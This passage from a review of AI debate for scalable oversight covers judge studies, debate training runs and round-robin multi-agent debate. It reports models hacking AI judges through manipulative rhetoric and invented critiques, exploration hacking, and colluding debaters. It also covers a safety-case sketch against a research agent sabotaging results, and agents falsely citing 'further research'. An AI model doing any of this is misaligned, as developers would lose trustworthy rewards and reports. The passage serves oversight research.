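| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right ones they rejected hardly changed. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a puzzle grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the worse mistake in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

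Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. The first condition was tested by comparing the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with a solution against the verdicts of a judge who had seen only the problem and the solution. In the successful pairings the critic was better, and judges who heard it came within 3 points of its macro-F1. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference did not predict where debate would help.

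As the table shows, the judge gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 82 percent of the consultancies it judged correctly, but in only 31 percent of the debates. The rate fell to 16 percent when the debate consisted of opening statements alone. Judges in the two unsuccessful pairings tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. In 2024, however, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. They suspected that weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Checking may help only when the judge can do it well.

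Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. The critic reads the solution before writing its opening statement, so that statement is already a reply, which is consistent with the 2022 suggestion that arguments need to respond to each other. A developer labeling answers could therefore use a shorter sequence of one answer, one critique and one verdict. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to test time, since rebuttals might still be useful in training.

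Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues describe them as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

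The judges' scores also came very close to the critic's. A judge is still useful because a developer may not be able to trust the critic's verdict. No critic in this experiment was trained with rewards for winning, so the results do not show how well these judges would resist one that had learned to mislead them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have prior opinions on public questions, unlike on questions about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate still helps judges who have such opinions. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, and they assessed 121 factual claims about the disease. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources that the judges could not see. Before and after each session, the judge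 decided whether the claim was true or false.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Debate helped both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 points. A lone consultant lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3 to 64.3 percent among skeptics. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead for skeptics, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Much of the lead among mainstream judges came from harm done by the consultant, who changed their verdict from right to wrong in 22.9 percent of sessions, compared with 8.6 percent for debate.

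Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. After a debate, it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as people. This rose to 78.5 percent when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of a human participant and let the debaters see this profile. Since GPT-4o also debated, the debaters' only built-in advantage over the judge was the sources.

Carro and colleagues published a similar test in October 2026, but their debaters had no private documents. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false general view of the topic, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debaters then argued over a narrower claim, for example whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Each person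 judged one session.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change. The 16-point rise overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group started below chance and would have reached about 50 percent by guessing again. Its final score was 7.6 points above chance and about 9 points above the consultancy group's. In another group, which read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one, 58.4 percent were right, but this was not significantly better than chance. More confident verdicts were more often correct. In a pooled sample that included people who later deliberated in panels, 61.3 percent of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of verdicts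 were that confident.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed models to hold a general belief that was true in half the cases and false in the rest, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-4o by 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy in the false-belief cases fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent.

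The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This refers to the change in accuracy, not to how accurate the judges were at the end. Without implanted beliefs, all five commercial models were more accurate after the debate than the human judges were. Carro and colleagues think the models probably already knew many of the relevant facts from their training data, which left little room for improvement. They also note that they wrote the statements themselves and that no subject experts checked them.

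How debaters present an argument can also affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study with 369 participants, rhetorical style shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### As the gap widens

Scalable oversight would eventually have to work across wider gaps in ability between judge and debaters than those in most of these experiments. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their model judges: Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, and the small open models too far behind. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the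 gap directly. Their human judges do not fit the pattern easily, since they were presumably the furthest behind and still benefited from debate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap more systematically by pairing models of different strengths as judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four datasets. They compared each model's performance with its general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. Elo ratings are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. More capable models were usually better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps even against stronger debaters.

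They then used curves fitted to these results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across larger gaps. The estimate allows for a chain in which a weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7 percent, and it approached 50 percent as the gap grew. The three other oversight games had success rates of only 9 to 14 percent, but a random player almost never wins those games, while a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimate for debate is therefore barely better than guessing. It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

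### Why the results differ

Differences in the kind of gap between judges and debaters explain much of this mixed record. In the tests with hidden stories and in the COVID-19 study, the debaters could supply facts that the judge lacked. The same was probably true in the study by Carro and colleagues, where the human judges knew little about the topics even though nobody hid a document from them. For judges who already have all the material, the best evidence here that debate can help is the three successful pairings in the study by Elasky and colleagues, though the other two pairings show that it doesn't always help.

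Whether debate appears to improve accuracy can depend on the baseline. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 78.9 percent of the time after debates and 76.6 percent after consultancies. It had been right about 85 percent of the time before hearing any arguments, so both procedures made it less accurate. In the 2024 experiments, judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate had little or no advantage over direct answering when no information was hidden from the judge.

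Consultancy is a weaker baseline when the experimenter assigns the consultant's position. Michael and colleagues had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time so that, as in a debate, neither answer was more likely to be correct at the start. But the more often the consultant is wrong, the more often it misleads the judge. Across all the COVID-19 consultancies that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37 percent of the time when it did not. With roughly equal numbers of each, the average was 60 percent. If the consultant had chosen its own position and been right 80 percent of the time, and judges had responded the same way, they would have been right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in debate. The two procedures would tie if the consultant were right about 70 percent of the time.

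This calculation probably overstates consultancy's accuracy, because a model that chooses its own answer tends to make mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues found such a pattern in 2024. From their existing sessions, they selected the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have given itself. That answer was correct for 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images. This selection did not raise debate's average accuracy, because a debate always includes both answers.

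When the model chose which answer to defend, debate lost its overall advantage. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either procedure, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. However, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were somewhat more likely to reject a right answer but much better at noticing a wrong one. Consultancy can therefore have higher average accuracy and still give a worse training signal, because it rewards the model for its mistakes.

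The choice of measure also helps explain why Elasky and colleagues found clear gains even though their consultants chose what to defend. A judge who trusts a model that is usually right will score well on accuracy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, and debate helped most with recognizing wrong ones. The measure doesn't fully account for the gains, because judges in the successful pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

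## Training models on the judge's verdict

Most of the judges described so far heard debates between models that had not been trained to win. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and each update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever won. The judge's earlier verdicts therefore increasingly shape the arguments it hears. A judge that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate, because a model can win without being right.

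Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and that one wrong answer in a hundred contains phrasing that makes the judge accept it 95 percent of the time. Such answers are too rare to matter in a test of the judge, but in training they receive more reward on average than right answers do. The model can also produce them without solving the problem, so they may spread until most of what the judge approves is wrong.

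Judge hacking is winning the judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

### AI judges and their weaknesses

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model gives the ratings that people give in RLHF. Kenton and colleagues expect RLAIF to become more common because many tasks have no answer key, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person can read quickly. People would then design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of rating each output.

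A recent experiment without debate shows how an AI judge can fail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the judges to train other models. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well (0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

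Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned ever higher scores from their own judge but eventually lower ones from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with reasoning judges learned to score highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but they did so with a systematic trick that deceived it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters ranked above several much stronger systems in creative writing. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers, which most debate experiments measure, may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the judge will work in training.

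*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger AI graders substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something else in the process prevents this. A critic rewarded for exposing the other model's mistakes might prevent it.

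### Early attempts in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Anthropic reported an attempt to train versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's. A debater received more reward the more strongly the judge favored its answer. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. The debaters became more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the improvement probably came from training the judge.

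Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had already tuned on human verdicts. A small model, Llama 3 8B, debated a copy of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training made it favor the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

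Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much text from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. This was much less true of consultants, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded the training judge in particular.

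Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77 percent of debates, and in 75 percent of cases when it instead read speeches for both sides by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues attribute most of debate's advantage to the judge seeing the evidence for both sides together. They also suggest that having an opponent during training makes simple tricks less rewarding.

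In both experiments, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. The results therefore show whether trained debaters help a judge, but not whether debate training improves the answers a model gives by itself. The second question matters more for scalable oversight, because developers want to use the trained model's answers.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

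Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model played both roles in a proposer-critic debate. As proposer (called the "generator" in the paper), it wrote a solution with an answer it chose itself, and as critic, a short critique. It could reason privately before writing in either role. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on the final answer. These votes set the proposer's reward, r, and the critic received 1 − r. Rewards from both roles were used to update the same model, while the judge stayed frozen.

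The judge itself solved 66.7 percent of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, as a new AI model might overtake the older one supervising it.

The researchers ran a baseline in which the judge rated the proposer's solution without hearing a critic. They also trained a model directly on the correct answers to estimate the best result a perfect judge could produce. In the baseline and debate runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

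To find out whether the proposer was hacking the judge, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. If the proposer then learns to make wrong solutions more persuasive but still gets 70 right, the judge might accept 67 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The share of solutions it accepts, and so the proposer's average reward, rises from 69 to 91 percent, but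 the MCC falls to 0.25.

The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

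Debate raised peak accuracy by only 2.1 points, about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's. They warn that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The comparison used four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run trained on the correct answers.

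The results after the peak matter more in practice. Developers who need a judge have no answer key, so they can't tell when to stop training the baseline. They see only the reward, which keeps rising as the answers get worse. With debate, training for too long does much less damage. But half of each training batch went to the critic, and the researchers had to lower the learning rate by a factor of four to keep training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

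### What the models learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to persuade the judge with manipulative commentary, a tone of authority and unjustified shortcuts. One of these habits appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts, but the researchers did not see the same manipulative behavior late in training.

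Another experiment helps explain why judge hacking spreads so easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the questions, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new questions better than mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while a mathematical method helps with only some. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behavior on many others.

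The researchers also tested whether debate training could overcome an instruction telling the proposer to give convincing but incorrect answers. The proposer followed the instruction at first but learned during training to ignore it, because a correct solution was an easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. The researchers describe this as a mild test, since they did not try to correct a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training.

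In another set of runs, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of debate without a rebuttal under the normal judge. Rebuttals gave no advantage with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues found that they made no difference at test time. Rebuttals may be most useful in training when the judge cannot solve the problem itself.

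The additional turn did not make the debate more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented errors, and the proposer's rebuttals relied on emphatic, accusatory language. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer's answers improved.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic needed a strict word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored. It soon won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

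Asking the critic to be honest did not help, because the reward had a stronger effect than the instruction. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack.

Kenton and colleagues compare a dishonest critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of its merits, and do not consider its dishonesty a failure in itself. At deployment, they keep only the proposer's first answer. But the proposer learns to answer correctly only if true objections sway the judge more than false ones.

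A critic that can identify the correct answer may also fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

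### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent project that similarly trained a Qwen3-30B model on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. The proposer became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. However, the critic learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

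Answers can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training responds to the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, not to the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose the judge first accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and later accepts 30 percent and 10 percent. It now rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. However, the difference may keep shrinking, and if it reaches zero, the proposer has nothing to learn from.

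Kenton and colleagues suspect that the Qwen project's setup caused the difference. The model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had a lot to learn in both roles. The two experiments also used different judge models, which makes their results harder to compare.

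Critique length may matter at least as much. The Qwen critic could write far more than 150 words, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit. The order of turns also differed, since the Qwen critic always spoke last, while the proposer had the final reply in DeepMind's longer debates. Neither team varied all these factors separately, and the Qwen results come from a single run of each kind, so the explanation remains uncertain.

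### Selecting answers instead of training

Because training runs are expensive, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to study the same pressures in experiments published in 2026. In this method, a model writes several answers and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. This favors whatever persuades the judge, much as training does, but leaves the model unchanged.

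For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was correct after reading each critique. The researchers could then calculate what would happen with any amount of selection. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N solutions, the probability that it is the best of n random draws is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

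With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favorite is chosen 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a single random draw. The researchers applied the same method to critiques, favoring those that lowered the judge's estimate most. They could therefore strengthen the proposer and critic independently, which is difficult in training.

The experiments used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the same method produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the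 proofs.

Critiques selected for swaying the judge had no measurable overall effect on accuracy compared with ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early runs, in which a critic that did not learn gave results no better than the baseline, or worse. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

During training, the proposer can discover a trick on one question and use it on the next, so an unchanging critic may fail once the proposer has learned what it overlooks. Best-of-N selection does not test for this because it treats each question separately. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and notes that its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic. It considers success with best-of-N selection necessary but not sufficient for a debate method to work in training.

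### What a safety case would require

Even if debate provided a reliable reward, developers would need further evidence that the trained system was safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what this evidence might look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, the agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

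The developers would first have to show that training had taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. The main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. For instance, two debaters might never use a strong counterargument that they do not want people to know about. The theoretical guarantees for debate would then not apply, because they assume that both sides play well.

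The DeepMind experiment provides limited evidence on this point. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training and found no consistent improvement on either side after about 40 percent of the run. This suggests that training had settled, but it could look just as settled if both models were avoiding a winning strategy. Buhl and colleagues propose training the critic further against a frozen proposer to see whether the proposer's reward falls. They know of no method that would give a firm guarantee.

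Kenton and colleagues also argue that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore want to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. They hope debate will then prevent the supervision mistakes that could teach a model harmful habits.

The developers would also have to show that the best way to play the game is to give correct answers. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues base their case on prover-estimator debate. It also requires human judgments without large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out during training, but the model can exploit a consistent bias. One example would be the shift toward whichever side used manipulative rhetoric, which Liu and colleagues measured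 in debates about detective mysteries. Since a model would stand in for the human judges during most of training, the developers would also need evidence that it imitated them faithfully.

Some questions may not suit debate even with good judges. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may come from long experience and be hard to defend step by step. A debater might also change the meaning of a term between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice.

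Next, the agent would have to stay honest after deployment, when it meets situations unlike those in training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it while it works by holding debates about its answers and actions. Each finished paper would also have to pass several debates about whether its claims are true.

Finally, the developers would have to show that the remaining errors could not do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent uses every uncaught error for sabotage. If it takes 2,000 actions and 0.1 percent of them are bad, it will take two bad actions on average. Sabotage that required twenty bad actions would then be very unlikely, as long as the agent could not carry a plan from one session to the next.

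This reasoning fails where a single bad action could be disastrous, because further training would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest that debates could assess possible actions before the agent takes them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for the research agent.

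## How discussion rounds and a majority vote produce an answer

Round-robin debate takes models as they are and turns several answers to a question into one. Du and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. N copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. Each copy receives the other copies' full replies and a request for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats with the latest replies until there have been T rounds, counting the first answers as round 1.
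4. The most frequent answer in the last round is the result.

In symbols, let q be the question and A(i, t) the reply of agent i in round t. Then:

A(i, 1) = M(q)

A(i, t) = M(q, A(i, t − 1), {A(j, t − 1) : j ≠ i}) for t = 2, …, T

result = the most frequent of the final answers in A(1, T), …, A(N, T)

M is one run of the model on the input in brackets, and its output can vary from run to run. In the second line, each agent writes its new reply after reading the question, its own last reply and the last replies of all the other agents. All agents update at the same time, so none sees another's new reply until the next round.

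Not all researchers count rounds the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, describe a very similar rule but number the first answers as round 0, so their "one round" is two rounds here. The vote can also end in a tie. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a 2026 reimplementation of the method, breaks ties by choosing the answer listed first. If three agents end with three different answers, this rule picks the first agent's answer, regardless of the arguments.

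### What it costs

With N agents and T rounds, the agents write N × T replies in total. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the N − 1 replies by others, for a total of N × (N − 1) × (T − 1) replies read. Three agents in two rounds write six replies and read six. Ten agents in five rounds write 50 and read 360, so reading soon becomes the larger share of the workload.

Du and colleagues found that three agents wrote about 524 tokens (word fragments) per grade-school math question over two rounds, compared with 112 for a single agent. These figures exclude the tokens the agents read. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a 2026 study of ten-agent teams, one debating team used 16,275 tokens per question, three times as many as when its agents only corrected their own work.

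Summarizing the other agents' replies before passing them on reduces how much each agent has to read. In the original experiments, it also raised accuracy on grade-school math from 85 to 87 percent. Passing on only the final answers reduces the reading further but is less effective. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 71.1 percent when agents saw each other's reasoning and 63.0 percent when they saw only the answers, which is no better than one agent working alone.

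### The original results

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, with three agents and two rounds. They compared debate against a single answer, a single agent that rechecked its own answer, and a majority vote among six independent answers, the same number of replies as in the debate.

| Task | One agent | One agent, rechecking | Majority vote | Debate |
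|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school math | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | none | 73.8% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

These figures come from the version published in 2024. The preprint of May 2023 reported 69.0 percent for the vote on arithmetic, so debate's lead over voting was 12.8 points in the preprint and 6.8 in the published version. The preprint also had no majority-vote baseline for any of the factual tasks, which were biographies, MMLU and legal chess moves. Biographies have no such baseline in either version, because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over free text. The 7.8-point gain on biographies shows that debate beat a single answer, but not that it beat simpler ways of combining several answers.

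Each task in the table except the biographies had only 100 questions, so debate's 4-point lead over voting on grade-school math amounts to four questions and is within the margin of error. But debate also led by 5 and 8 points on two other samples of the same problems. With GPT-4, it led by 4 points on MMLU and by 11 on harder competition mathematics.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved. In 2026, teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents scored 97 to 99 percent on the same kind of grade-school problems, which leaves almost no errors for debate to correct.

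### What happens during the rounds

Du and colleagues had no guarantee that the agents would agree, but they usually did. Their final rate of agreement was about 89 percent on arithmetic, grade-school math and MMLU. The researchers described the models as "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. A Llama model with such training reached 100 percent agreement on MMLU, compared with 74.3 percent for one without it.

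The wording of the prompt also mattered. One version asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", while another told agents to use those opinions as "additional advice". The second made agents slower to change their answers, and agreement after three rounds of debate on grade-school math was 92.3 percent, compared with 96.1 percent under the first. The debates took longer to settle, but the final answers were better. An agent that changes its answer too easily may drop a correct one before the others have considered the reasoning behind it.

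Sometimes all the agents began with wrong answers and finished with the right one. In one example, two agents calculating 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18 first answered 269 and 369. After reading each other's work, both gave the correct answer, 275. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 275, because neither agent had proposed it. The researchers give this as evidence that debate does more than amplify an answer already in the group.

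Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. When two agents disagreed about whether the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born in Spain or Cuba, both settled on Cuba in the next round and wrote that "further research" had confirmed it. They had done no research, because the procedure let them consult only each other's replies. Du and colleagues note that in such cases agents converge on one fact that is not necessarily correct.

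The researchers also noticed that agents changed their minds easily about facts they had first disagreed on, but were very hard to persuade when they had all given the same answer. Asking agents how confident they were didn't reveal this difference, since they reported high confidence in everything. The researchers suggested that ease of persuasion might be a better measure of how sure a model is. But copies of one model can share a false belief, and they would be just as hard to persuade then.

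*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous. A ballot that asked agents to verify answers corrected errors when held before the debate but had no effect afterward. A unanimous final vote may therefore be weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Who reads whose answers

In the original method, every agent reads every other agent's responses, and most later work has kept this arrangement. Motger and colleagues found it in 72.2 percent of the 151 approaches they examined. Agents reply simultaneously in 47.0 percent and speak in turn in 42.4 percent. When agents speak in turn, early speakers can anchor the rest, and few studies control for speaking order.

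Other designs let each agent read only a few peers. Some fix the links in advance, such as in a ring, while others use training data to learn which links to keep. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, compared several such schemes using eight agents, each of which read two others. With GPT-4o-mini and the full 14 rounds, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.3 percent for both a fixed ring and learned links, and 76.9 percent when each agent drew two new peers at random every round. Differences this small could easily be noise, so the learned links showed no advantage that would justify the extra work.

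Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, select messages instead of links. Before each round, another model picks out the replies that disagree most with each other and with the current majority, and the agents read only those. The argument for doing so is that near-identical replies add little information. If N equally reliable estimates have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

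N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and ten to 1.8, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than 2. The formula simplifies considerably by treating answers as unbiased numerical estimates, but it shows why adding more copies of one model soon stops helping.

The full method also shows agents an uncertainty score for each reply and the result of the last vote. It raised average accuracy over ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points for four small models. But the filter doesn't check which replies are correct, so it gives a mistaken minority the same prominence as a correct one.

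### Identical or mixed models

Different models might make different mistakes, which would lower the correlation between their answers. Du and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate 20 math problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

Larger tests have been less encouraging. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of three small models usually scored somewhere between the worst and the best single-model teams. *The Cost of Consensus* compared single-model teams with mixed teams of ten agents, five from each of two models. The mixed team did worse than the better single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On a hard set of math problems, a team of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7 percent, while a team of only Qwen models scored 58.8 percent. A Llama and Ministral team was an exception. It scored 62.0 percent on the same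 problems, while the two single-model teams scored 39.3 and 20.7 percent. Mixing models can clearly help, but these results don't show how to choose the combination in advance.

A simpler way to add variety is to give copies of one model different personas. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1 to 74.2 percent.

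### Counting confident answers for more

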